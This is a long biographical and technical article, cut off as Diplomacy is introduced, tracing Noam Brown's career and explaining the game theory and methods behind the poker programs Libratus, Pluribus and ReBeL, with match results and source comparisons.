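# Noam Brown's career, from poker AI at Carnegie Mellon to reasoning research at OpenAI

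## Brown's career in outline and the ideas needed to follow it

Noam Brown is an artificial intelligence researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He first became known for Libratus, a poker program he built as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University with his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm. In 2017 it became the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker. At Facebook's AI research laboratory, FAIR, he worked on Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, and on Cicero, which negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy. He then moved to OpenAI and helped to create o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. He now works there on multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents work together or compete.

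The table gives the main dates. "About" marks a date that depends on inference.

| Years | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| to about 2008 | Rutgers University | Bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science |
| about 2008 to 2010 | Private trading | Algorithmic trading |
| about 2010 to 2012 | Federal Reserve Board | Research on algorithmic trading in financial markets |
| 2012 to 2020 | Carnegie Mellon University | Master's in robotics, PhD in computer science |
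| about the start of 2019 to 2023 | Facebook, later Meta | Research scientist at FAIR |
| since 2023 | OpenAI | Reasoning models, then multi-agent systems |

### Before the doctorate

Noam Brown was born in Israel and was 31 in 2019, according to MIT Technology Review's profile that year, *Noam Brown*. He took his first degree at Rutgers, in New Jersey, the host Jon Krohn said in SuperDataScience's *A.I. For Crushing Humans at Poker and Board Games* (2022). *Noam Brown*, a profile on the recruiting site Weekday, dates the degree to 2008. That profile is unreliable, since it lists him at Facebook and OpenAI at the same time, but Brown's own account points to the same year. In No Priors' *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, an interview he gave while still at Meta, he said he spent a couple of years in algorithmic trading and then two at the Federal Reserve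 before starting graduate school in 2012.

Towards the end of his undergraduate years, Brown took up algorithmic trading, which means buying and selling securities by computer program. He found it fun, rather like a game in which the score is the day's profit or loss, but he told No Priors that it was not the most fulfilling thing he could do with his life. He wanted to do research, at first in economics.

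According to his website, Brown worked in the International Financial Markets section of the Federal Reserve Board, which runs the US central bank. He hoped to learn how to structure markets to encourage more socially useful behavior. The work drew him to game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. He planned to do a PhD in economics on game theory.

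He gave No Priors two reasons for changing his mind. An economist with a good idea has to get it through legislation, which is slow, while a computer scientist can simply build it. He had also noticed that much of the most exciting work in game theory was happening in computer science. In Meta Research's *Q&A with 2019 Innovator Under 35 Noam Brown* (2019), he had already mentioned wanting to build things, so his explanation has at least been consistent, though he gave both accounts after he had succeeded in the field.

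When Brown reached graduate school, a professor there was looking for someone to research poker. Brown had played for low stakes at school and in college, more for the strategy than the gambling, and as an undergraduate he had written a poker program that did terribly. AI did not look like a safe career in 2012, and he recalls writing to a professor that he feared it was a dead field and that he might not find a job afterwards. According to Krohn, he also earned a master's degree in robotics at Carnegie Mellon and worked for Google DeepMind before he joined Facebook.

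### Facebook and OpenAI

Brown planned to become a professor after a single year in industry. Facebook offered to let him start immediately, before he graduated, and to pay him during the three months he would spend traveling to faculty interviews. He was making $35,000 a year as a graduate student, he told SuperDataScience, and he accepted. After about six months he had university offers that excited him, but he turned them down because he had excellent collaborators at Facebook, could pursue any research he liked, and had more resources than a professor would. He made up his mind after talking with a professor who had once worked at AT&T Labs. The professor told him that when AT&T moved away from long-term research, its prominent researchers all found good university jobs, so Brown could expect to return to academia later if he wanted to.

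This overlap explains why sources from 2019 describe him in two ways. A Carnegie Mellon news item from 6 November 2018, *CSD's Sandholm, Brown To Receive Minsky Medal* (Spice, 2018), called him only a PhD student. On 25 June 2019, *Noam Brown Named MIT Technology Review 2019 Innovator Under 35* (Spice, 2019) called him both a PhD student and a research scientist at Facebook, and said he would defend his thesis in August. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) lists both affiliations in the version published at a 2019 conference, as does the Pluribus paper, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm). Brown also used both titles in a talk at MIT, *AI for Imperfect-Information Game Settings*. He probably started at Facebook around the turn of 2019, because American universities hold most of their faculty interviews in the first months of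 the year and he already worked at Facebook when he went to his. He received his doctorate in 2020, and his thesis won a prize (AAMAS, *Dissertation Award*).

By early 2023 Brown knew he wanted to work next on a general way for AI systems to use extra computation while solving a problem. Companies were improving language models by spending more and more on training, while the computation behind each answer stayed fixed. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), an interview published that February, he pointed out that poker and Go programs had used extra computation during play, but always through methods fairly specific to the game. He thought a truly general method could bring huge gains.

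He made the economic side of the argument on the No Priors podcast. He estimated that the models of the day had probably cost about $50 million to train. He could imagine a $500 million model, and perhaps a $5 billion one if a government or a very large company paid for it, but a $100 billion model no longer seemed realistic to him. Producing an answer, by contrast, cost only about a penny and took a second or so. He wanted to know what a model could do if it spent ten seconds or an hour on an answer.

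Silicon Valley courted Brown when he looked for a new job that year, according to a May 2025 Reuters article carried by the Gulf Times and Kuwait Times (the latter as *OpenAI, Google and xAI battle for superstar AI talent*). He had lunch with Google co-founder Sergey Brin and played poker at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. An eager investor flew in by private jet to see him. Brown told Reuters he chose OpenAI because it was willing to put both people and computing power behind the work that excited him.

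He added that OpenAI was "actually financially not the best option that I had". Reuters gave no figures for his offers, so his word is the only evidence for this. The article does report pay of more than $10 million a year for top OpenAI researchers and packages of $20 million a year at Google DeepMind, but those figures describe the market around 2025, two years after he made his choice. His stated reason is better supported, because he had argued publicly for this line of research before he changed employers.

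He has stayed at OpenAI since. In November 2026 he advised promising students to drop out of university and join an AI lab now, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. When asked why he had finished his own studies, he said they came before the current boom.

### The ideas behind the work

Poker is an imperfect-information game because each player holds cards that the other cannot see, whereas in chess both players see the whole position. A poker player with two kings cannot tell whether the opponent has two aces or a weak hand, so the player needs one strategy that covers every hand the opponent might have. Brown and his co-authors therefore define a strategy as a set of probabilities for the available actions in each group of situations that the player cannot tell apart.

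Those probabilities matter because, when information is hidden, how good a move is can depend on how often a player makes it. In the SuperDataScience interview, Brown contrasts this with the Sicilian Defense in chess, which is no worse for a player who uses it in every game than for one who uses it in a tenth of them. In the last round of a poker hand with $100 in the pot, a player might bet another $100 while holding either an unbeatable hand or nothing. The opponent can fold or pay $100 to see the cards. Calling wins $200 against a bluff and loses $100 against the strong hand, so it is profitable if more than a third of the bets are bluffs. If the player bluffs more often than that, the opponent does best to always call, and every bluff loses $100. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent does best to always fold, so the bluffs win the pot but the strong hands earn nothing extra.

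If exactly one in three bets is a bluff, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. If the opponent calls half the time, a bluff wins $100 as often as it loses $100, so on average bluffing does no better than giving up, and the bettor has no reason to change either. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

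Poker between two people is also a two-player zero-sum game, since a $20 win for one is a $20 loss for the other. In such games, nobody can beat an equilibrium strategy on average, even if they know it in full, provided the players take turns in each seat. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to throw each shape a third of the time. Brown's thesis slides, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, use a variant that doubles the stakes whenever either player throws scissors. Throwing each shape equally often now loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always throws rock. The equilibrium strategy becomes 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, and every reply to that mix averages exactly zero.

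A strategy that only avoids losing can still win money at poker. The game is complicated enough that people constantly make mistakes, and Brown told No Priors that an equilibrium player can simply wait for those mistakes and profit from them. The same strategy is a poor way to win money at rock-paper-scissors, because no throw counts as a mistake against it.

Programs can find these strategies through self-play, starting with random moves and improving by playing against copies of themselves. Brown described to SuperDataScience how bluffing emerges. The program raises with a bad hand, its copy folds, and the program starts raising with bad hands more often. The copy then does better by calling more, so bluffs start to lose money and become less frequent. Nobody has to program in an idea of deception, because the program learns when to bluff as it learns any other action, from wins and losses.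 With the method that Brown and colleagues use, the strategy may keep changing from round to round, but the average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

Self-play and equilibrium strategies do not offer the same assurance outside two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, the others can gang up on one, and no strategy prevents that. Where cooperation matters, there may also be several equilibria, and a program may find one that people do not use. Brown gives the example of a self-driving car that learns without any human data. It might learn to drive on the left, which is a workable convention but the wrong one in Manhattan, where people drive on the right.

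Search is computation during play to find a better move in the current situation. A chess program looks perhaps ten moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards to the best move now. This method fails when information is hidden, as in the doubled-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors when the first player secretly writes down a choice and the second player then answers. A program that looks only one move ahead needs a value for "the first player has written rock". Against an equilibrium opponent, the values for rock, paper and scissors are all zero, so every mix looks equally good. The program might settle on 80% rock and 10% each of the others. An opponent who knew this mix would answer with paper and win 0.6 points per round on average. The value of having written rock depends on how often the player writes rock, just as the value of a bluff depends on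 how often the player bluffs, and a search method for poker has to account for that.

Search is one way to use test-time compute, the computation a system performs while playing or answering rather than during training. Brown explained the idea to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel by saying that a student who has five hours for the SAT will probably do a lot better than one who has five minutes. Brown (2026) applies the idea to language models in *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course. Training costs had grown rapidly, while a question to ChatGPT without reasoning still cost less than a cent. Reasoning models added a second way to improve results, by spending more on each answer.

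The evidence for Brown's work differs between the three institutions. The Carnegie Mellon poker programs played public matches against professionals, and Brown and Sandholm published the programs' methods in full. The teams at Facebook published papers and tested their programs with human players. For OpenAI, the evidence is mostly company statements, credits and interviews. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) remarked that the public had not yet seen how the multi-agent system under discussion works.

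## Poker research at Carnegie Mellon, tested in matches and papers

### Sandholm's group and Claudico's defeat

Tuomas Sandholm joined Carnegie Mellon in 2001 and works on both AI and economics, including problems that combine them. He had published on poker programs since at least 2006, six years before Brown arrived as a doctoral student. According to Spice, his algorithms generate the weekly transplant plan for a US-wide kidney exchange.

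His group's main test was heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. Players can bet any amount up to all their chips. In the research version, both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, and one of them must make an opening bet of 100 chips, called the big blind. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand so they can compare matches at different stakes. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths per hand. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizable margin, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

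In 2015 the group's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four of the ten best players of this game. It lost by 732,713 chips, or 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Sandholm's *The State of Techniques for Solving Large Imperfect-Information Games, Including Poker* credits three main co-authors, Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Christian Kroer, for the research Sandholm presented alongside the match. To reduce luck, the organizers dealt every hand twice, giving one professional the cards that Claudico held against another. Even so, Moravčík and colleagues note that 80,000 hands may be too few to separate players whose skill differs considerably.

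The professionals found some of Claudico's bets absurd, such as one of $19,000 to win a $700 pot. Its successor, Libratus, also made outsized bets on small pots. Spice, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that by 2019 professionals had begun to change their play in response.

### The blueprint strategy

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for a computer to visit even once. Libratus therefore began with an abstraction, a smaller game that keeps as much of the original's strategy as possible. The solution to that smaller game was its blueprint strategy. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the abstraction left out most bet sizes, since a bet of $101 calls for nearly the same response as a bet of $100. It kept every hand separate in the first two betting rounds but grouped similar hands in the last two, sorting 55 million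 possible hands into 2.5 million groups in the third round and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million in the fourth. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the resulting game had about 10¹² decision points.

To solve it, Libratus used a form of counterfactual regret minimization, a method that Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. During self-play, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action at each decision would have done than the program's actual mix of actions.

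Suppose the program must either call or raise. It has no experience yet, so it gives each action a probability of one half. It tries both and finds that calling earns $100 and raising earns $50, so the mix is worth $75 on average. Calling did $25 better than the mix and raising did $25 worse, so their regrets become +25 and −25. After this update, the program passes the $75 back to the previous decision in the hand and repeats the calculation there.

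The next time it reaches this decision, the program chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so it always calls. Suppose calling now loses $50, while raising would have earned $10. The regret for raising goes up by 60, to +35, and the regret for calling stays at +25. The program then calls with probability 25/60 and raises with probability 35/60. The average of these changing mixes approaches an equilibrium.

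Sandholm's group had already made this method run on larger problems. In *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*, Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm split the work across many computers. For Libratus, Brown and Sandholm added a way to skip actions that had done very badly. Once an action's regret R falls below a negative threshold C, the program explores it only with probability K/(K + C − R), where K is a positive constant, so it explores actions with worse regret less often. The program cannot drop an action for good, because the action's regret may recover as the opponent's strategy changes. Skipping these actions made the calculation about three times as fast.

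### Subgame solving during play

The blueprint strategy alone was little improvement over the group's Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. It lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, give or take 15. Removing rarely used actions turned the loss into a win of 18, give or take 21, and with subgame solving, Libratus won by 63, give or take 28. Most of the gain therefore came from computation during play, an approach Brown later pursued at OpenAI.

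Libratus normally followed the blueprint strategy for the first two betting rounds. At the third, it built a new abstraction of the rest of the hand, without grouping any cards, and solved it during play. Each time the opponent bet, it built and solved another abstraction that included the exact bet size. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. Libratus also increased or decreased all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8% from hand to hand, so its opponents faced unfamiliar bets.

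In a game with hidden information, nobody can solve one part in isolation from the rest. Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this with a coin toss in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Player 1 sees how the coin landed, but player 2 does not. Player 1 can either sell the coin, gaining $0.50 for heads or losing $0.50 for tails, or let player 2 guess how it landed. Player 1 gains $1 if the guess is wrong and loses $1 if it is right. Player 2's payoff is always the negative of player 1's.

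Let p be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. If the coin is heads, offering the guess earns player 1 an average of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. If it is tails, the offer earns 2p − 1. Player 2 wants neither amount to beat the sale price:

- For heads, 1 − 2p must be no more than 0.5, so p must be at least 1/4.
- For tails, 2p − 1 must be no more than −0.5, so p must be at most 1/4.

Player 2 should guess heads exactly a quarter of the time, which holds player 1 to an average of zero. Always guessing heads would let player 1 sell every heads coin, offer every tails coin and average $0.75. If the sale prices are swapped, player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time. Player 2's best strategy therefore depends on the price of a sale that player 1 has already turned down, even though the guessing game is the same in both cases.

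These answers match the ones in the paper's introduction to the game. Later in the paper, Brown and Sandholm mistakenly reverse the first answer, giving it as heads three quarters of the time. With the game's payoffs, that would let player 1 average $0.50.

### Making subgame solving safe

Earlier programs usually assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint strategy up to that point. Suppose the blueprint has player 1 offer the guess on three quarters of heads coins and half of tails coins. The coin is then heads 60% of the time when player 1 offers the guess, so player 2 would always guess heads. Player 1 could exploit this by offering the guess only on tails coins. Brown and Sandholm call this approach unsafe subgame solving.

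Safe methods, which Neil Burch and colleagues introduced in 2014, drop the assumption. They change the subgame so that the opponent, with any hand, can either play on or collect what that hand could have earned against the blueprint strategy. The new strategy must then keep every possible hand from earning more than that amount.

In the paper's example, player 2's blueprint is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeit. Against it, player 1 earns nothing on average by offering a heads coin and $0.50 by offering a tails coin. Player 2 can hold player 1 to those amounts or less by guessing heads with any probability p from 1/2 to 3/4 and tails otherwise. Any p in that range is safe, but the best choice, 1/4, is outside it.

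Reach, the paper's first improvement, accounts for mistakes the opponent must already have made. A player who offers a heads coin for nothing gives up a sale worth $0.50. Player 2 can therefore let that offer earn up to $0.50 without making it a better choice than selling. The safe range now runs from 1/4 to 3/4 and includes the best answer. In hold'em, the same reasoning lets Libratus give little weight to the possibility that an opponent holds a two and a seven of different suits late in a hand, because a good player would already have folded this worst of starting hands.

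The second improvement replaces cautious upper limits on what each hand can earn with estimates from the blueprint strategy. This gives up the guarantee that the new strategy is no worse than the blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm proved that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, a perfect opponent can gain at most 2Δ more than it could against the best strategy available in those subgames. Libratus used unsafe solving once in each hand, when play first reached the third round, and safe solving after that.

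Brown and Sandholm compared the methods in simplified forms of hold'em small enough to calculate exploitability. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to an opponent who plays the best possible reply than an equilibrium strategy would, so lower is better. The table gives it in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
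|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint strategy only | 91.28 | 41.41 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe subgame solving | 5.514 | 396.8 | 79.34 |
| Earlier safe method (Maxmargin) | 43.43 | 19.50 | 234.4 |
| New safe method with Reach and estimates | 22.58 | 9.840 | 72.59 |

Unsafe solving did best in the small game but was almost ten times worse than no subgame solving in the large one. The new method cut exploitability to about a quarter of the blueprint's level or less in all three games. The figures for the small game may be misprints, because Brown and Sandholm give values ten times lower in the preprint. The lower values look more plausible, since they list a coarser blueprint for the same game at 37.374 there, and a finer one would normally do better. The ranking of the methods is the same with either set of values.

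A second experiment tested how the program responded to bets outside its abstraction. The opponent could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, but the abstraction had no three-quarter bet. When the program treated that bet as a nearby size, its exploitability was 1,465, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand in ordinary hold'em. Solving a new subgame for each such bet cut this to 119.1.

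### Overnight repairs

Libratus still rounded unusual bets in the first two rounds, where it mostly followed the blueprint strategy, so its opponents could look for sizes it handled badly. Each night it picked three first-round bet sizes based on how often opponents had used them and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint. It computed responses to them and added those that were ready by morning.

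In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm contrasted Libratus, which fixed weaknesses in its own strategy, with earlier poker programs that learned to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. Most of Libratus's repairs would therefore help against any opponent. But Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that some repairs assumed the opponent would use the new bet size, and Libratus applied those only against opponents who used it most of the time.

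All this required a supercomputer. Brown and Sandholm put the total computation at about 25 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). More than half went to experiments and evaluation. The blueprint strategy took about 6 million, and subgame solving and the repairs took about 3 million each. In his thesis slides, Brown gives only 3 million core-hours for training, at a cost of about $100,000. Libratus used half the cores on each machine, which may explain the difference.

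### The January 2017 match

Libratus played Dong Kim, Jimmy Chou, Daniel McAulay and Jason Les at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from 11 to 30 January 2017. All four specialized in heads-up no-limit hold'em, and Kim and Les had already played against Claudico. The four players studied the program together between sessions. Each received at least $20,000 from a $200,000 prize fund, and they divided the remaining $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the player who finished last.

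After 120,000 hands over 20 days, Libratus led by $1,766,250 in chips, Carnegie Mellon University reported. It also beat each player individually. Its lead averaged $14.72 per hand. With a big blind of $100, that matches the rate Brown and Sandholm published, 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

*Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017) instead gave the rate as 14.7 big blinds "per game", which is a hundred times too high because a game here means one hand. It also put the winnings at more than $1.8 million. That would be at least 150 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so the January figure fits the published rate better.

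The length of the match reduced the role of luck, and both players started each hand with fresh stacks, so a big win or loss did not carry over into the next hand. Brown and Sandholm report 99.98% statistical significance, which means that players of equal skill would produce a gap that large in roughly two of every 10,000 such matches. This implies a standard error of about 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand. If hands varied as much in 2015, the standard error for Claudico's 80,000 hands was about 50 thousandths, and its loss of 91 thousandths per hand fell just short of the usual standard for significance. The calculation treats hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match.

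The match cannot show that Libratus was close to unbeatable. Four people had 20 days to find its weaknesses while it was repairing them, and another opponent might have found more. Moravčík and colleagues note that head-to-head results are a poor guide to how close a strategy is to equilibrium, and full no-limit hold'em is too large to calculate exploitability exactly. Sandholm said after the match that the best AI now surpassed the best humans at strategic reasoning with imperfect information. The result supports that claim only for one two-player game, and six-player poker required a different program, Pluribus.

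Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode outlining each of Libratus's main algorithms, but did not release the program because people play this game for money. They had also licensed the technology exclusively to Strategic Machine, a company Sandholm founded and both men partly owned.

### DeepStack and the claim to be first

A rival program, DeepStack, had beaten professionals a few weeks earlier. Its developers, from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, included Michael Bowling, who had helped invent counterfactual regret minimization.

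| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of play | 7 November to 12 December 2016 | 11 to 30 January 2017 |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | 4 leading heads-up specialists |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Win, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | 492 | 147 |
| Prize money | 8,750 Canadian dollars for the top three | $200,000 shared by all four |
| Paper in *Science* | March 2017 | December 2017 |

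DeepStack beat professionals at this game before Libratus did, but Libratus was the first to beat top specialists in it. Their win rates are not comparable because DeepStack's opponents were not heads-up specialists and most had less at stake. Only 11 of DeepStack's 33 opponents finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play. DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin and probably beat the other one too.

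Moravčík and colleagues could draw conclusions from such short matches because they corrected for luck, using DeepStack's estimates of what each hand was worth. The correction reduced the random spread in the results by 85%.

Brown and Sandholm object that nobody had shown DeepStack beating earlier leading programs, whereas Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8. Moravčík and colleagues instead tested DeepStack with a technique that searches for a strategy's weaknesses. The technique won more than three big blinds per hand against three earlier programs but lost to DeepStack. They did not test Libratus this way, and the technique can miss weaknesses, so neither team showed that its program was stronger than the other's.

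The programs shared the central idea of computing new responses to an opponent's exact bets. DeepStack did so at every decision, looking a limited distance ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of what lay beyond. This took under five seconds on a single graphics card. Libratus solved subgames through to the end of the hand, but usually only from the third round. In their paper on subgame solving, Brown and Sandholm say that DeepStack used a similar technique "following our study", but in *Science* they call the two developments independent and concurrent. Moravčík and colleagues also describe them as independent.

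### Honors and the dissertation

The paper on safe and nested subgame solving won a best paper award at the 2017 NIPS conference, now called NeurIPS. Brown and Sandholm jointly received the 2018 Marvin Minsky Medal from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence for Libratus. Spice reported that the conference had given the medal only once before, to the team behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. In 2019 MIT Technology Review put Brown on its Innovators Under 35 list, in the Visionary category, also for Libratus.

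Brown held an Open Philanthropy AI fellowship, which funds research rather than rewarding a particular result. Open Philanthropy chose him and six other doctoral researchers from more than 180 applicants in May 2018, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018). The funder looked for academic excellence and an interest in the long-term effects of AI, and set aside about $1,245,000 over five years for all seven fellows.

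His 2020 dissertation, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, went beyond Libratus. In his slides, Brown shows how slowly CFR+, the form of counterfactual regret minimization that Libratus used for subgames, can recover from an early mistake. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. Trying them equally often gives an average of about −333,333, so the first two start with regrets of about 333,333 that differ by only 1. CFR+ takes 471,407 rounds to settle completely on the better one. Weighting each round by its number reduces the influence of the early rounds and cuts the total to 970. A related version, discounted CFR, consistently did better than CFR+ in Brown's experiments.

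Brown also developed Deep CFR with colleagues at Facebook. It uses a neural network to estimate regrets instead of grouping similar hands.

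## Game research at Facebook and Meta, tested against human players

### Pluribus and the problem of six players

Brown's first major result at Facebook was Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em that he and Sandholm published in July 2019. The equilibrium guarantee that Libratus relied on does not extend to six players.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the difficulty with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Suppose three players each choose an equilibrium independently. The first chooses 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and takes 12, the second chooses 1, 5 and 9 and takes 1, and the third chooses 2, 6 and 10 and takes 2. They end up bunched together although each followed an equilibrium. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum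 games, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

Nobody knows a fast general method for computing an equilibrium with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up equilibrium as the goal and set out to build a program that beats strong players in practice.

Pluribus still learned its blueprint strategy through self-play, with a form of counterfactual regret minimization that simulates a hand and then updates one player's strategy. Early in training, Pluribus weighted each round in proportion to its number, as in Brown's dissertation. After 1,000 rounds, this weighting cuts the weight of the first, random round from one in 1,000 to about one in 500,000. The blueprint took eight days on a single 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, and renting the server would have cost about $144. Libratus's blueprint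 had taken roughly 480 times as many core-hours.

### Looking a few moves ahead

Pluribus mostly followed the blueprint in the first betting round and searched for a better strategy in later rounds. Libratus had searched through to the end of the hand, but that takes too much computation with six players, so Pluribus searched only a few moves ahead. It then needed a value for each situation where the search stopped, and in poker that value depends on how everyone plays the rest of the hand.

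In its search, Pluribus assumed that each player could finish the hand using either the blueprint or one of three versions of it, which leaned towards folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus evaluated a lopsided strategy, such as betting only with strong hands, its simulated opponents could fold more often and make that strategy less effective. The search therefore favored balanced strategies. Pluribus also calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting on its actual hand.

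Pluribus ran on two processors and took about 20 seconds per hand when it played copies of itself. Facebook AI (2019) said the earlier methods could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computation.

### The Pluribus matches

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two ways. In the first, 13 professionals took turns filling five seats against one copy of the program for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They shared $50,000 according to their results and played under fixed aliases, so they could study one another's habits. In the second, one professional played against five copies for 5,000 hands. The copies could not deliberately collude against the human, because Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents and had no information about who they were.

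Both tests used a statistical correction for luck. The table gives Pluribus's lead in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Opponents | Hands | Lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

For the first test, Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.028, which is the chance of a result at least this good if Pluribus had no real advantage. Facebook AI gives 0.021, but the lead and standard error fit 0.028. The advantage was probably real, but the 95% confidence interval for its size runs from about zero to nearly 100.

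Elias and Ferguson together lost by 32, with a p-value of 0.014, but Ferguson's loss alone was not statistically significant. Loeliger played after Brown and Sandholm had submitted the final version of their paper. Facebook AI notes that many considered him the best in the world at this form of poker, and his loss was well within the margin of error. The matches support the claim that Pluribus could beat a table of elite professionals, but they do not show that it was better than the best one.

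Scientific American's *Humans Fold* pointed out that Pluribus won at a lower rate than Libratus or DeepStack. The rates are hard to compare because each player makes forced bets less often at a larger table. A player who folds every hand loses, on average, only a third as much per hand with six players as with two.

*Science* put Pluribus on its cover, according to Brown's website. The journal also named it a runner-up for the 2019 Breakthrough of the Year. *Runners-up* (Pennisi, Culotta and colleagues, 2019) lists it with a milestone in quantum computing and a treatment for most cases of cystic fibrosis.

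### ReBeL: search during training as well as play

Pluribus searched only while playing. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go, also searched while learning, so each improvement in its search produced better training examples. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) extended searching during both learning and play to games with hidden cards, in a program called ReBeL.

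The example starts with a game in which each player receives one card from a 52-card deck and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with every possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card that player actually holds. Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so they can all update the odds that each player holds each card.

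The two versions are strategically identical if the players know each other's strategies, but the second has no private information. Each position in the second version consists of the public actions plus 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. Brown and colleagues call this a public belief state. In a two-player zero-sum game, every such state has a single value, so a neural network can learn to estimate it, much as AlphaZero's network estimates the value of a chess position.

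ReBeL trains that network as follows:

1. It starts from the current public belief state and searches a few moves ahead, using the network to value the positions where the search stops.
2. It adds the value that the search found for the starting state to the network's training examples.
3. It picks one of the positions where the search stopped and repeats the process from there until the game ends.

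DeepStack had also used a network of this kind, but its developers trained it on randomly generated situations. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. In a simplified form of hold'em, a network they trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while one trained through self-play came close to equilibrium.

Real play still poses a problem because opponents do not reveal their strategies. In the doubled-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, a search might estimate the first player's strategy as 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. The best reply to exactly that mix is to always play paper, which an opponent could then beat with scissors. ReBeL avoids this by stopping at a random round of its calculation and assuming that everyone plays the strategies from that round. It may then settle on rock one time and paper another, but Brown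 and colleagues proved that its choices average out to nearly an equilibrium if the network is accurate.

ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals in the Libratus match. It won by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 69, which is statistically significant but covers only one opponent. Against the older program Baby Tartanian8 it won by 9, compared with 63 for Libratus, so the results do not show that ReBeL was stronger than Libratus. Its main advance was needing far less poker knowledge, although Brown and colleagues still used some to limit it to at most nine bet sizes. It also used much more computing power than Pluribus, with up to 128 machines, each with eight graphics cards, generating training data.

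The team released its code for the bluffing game Liar's Dice but withheld the poker version, which could have helped people cheat because it adapted within seconds to any bet or stack size. Meta AI's *ReBeL* (2020) lists three limits: the program must know the exact rules, its guarantees cover only two-player zero-sum games, and the computation becomes unmanageable when players share little knowledge. Hold'em has 1,326 possible hands per player, but Brown has since pointed out that the 40 hidden pieces in the board game Stratego allow vastly more arrangements. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), Student of Games, a program from 2023, uses the same approach as ReBeL.

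### Hanabi and cooperation

Brown also worked on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. With Adam Lerer, Hengyuan Hu and Jakob Foerster, he developed a search method in which one player looks for a better move, assuming the others follow an agreed convention. In December 2019 Facebook AI called their program the first to exceed elite human play at Hanabi. The claim rested on the judgment of experienced players who had evaluated the program, which is weaker evidence than a match. Playing well with partners who share a convention is also easier than playing with strangers.

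### Why Diplomacy needed human data

In June 2019, Brown told Meta Research that AI was far behind people in settings that mix cooperation and competition, such as negotiation. He expected this to become a major research area over the next five years. His team went on to use the game Diplomacy to test AI in such a setting.

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centers. They negotiate non-binding agreements in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Armies of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs another's support to advance.

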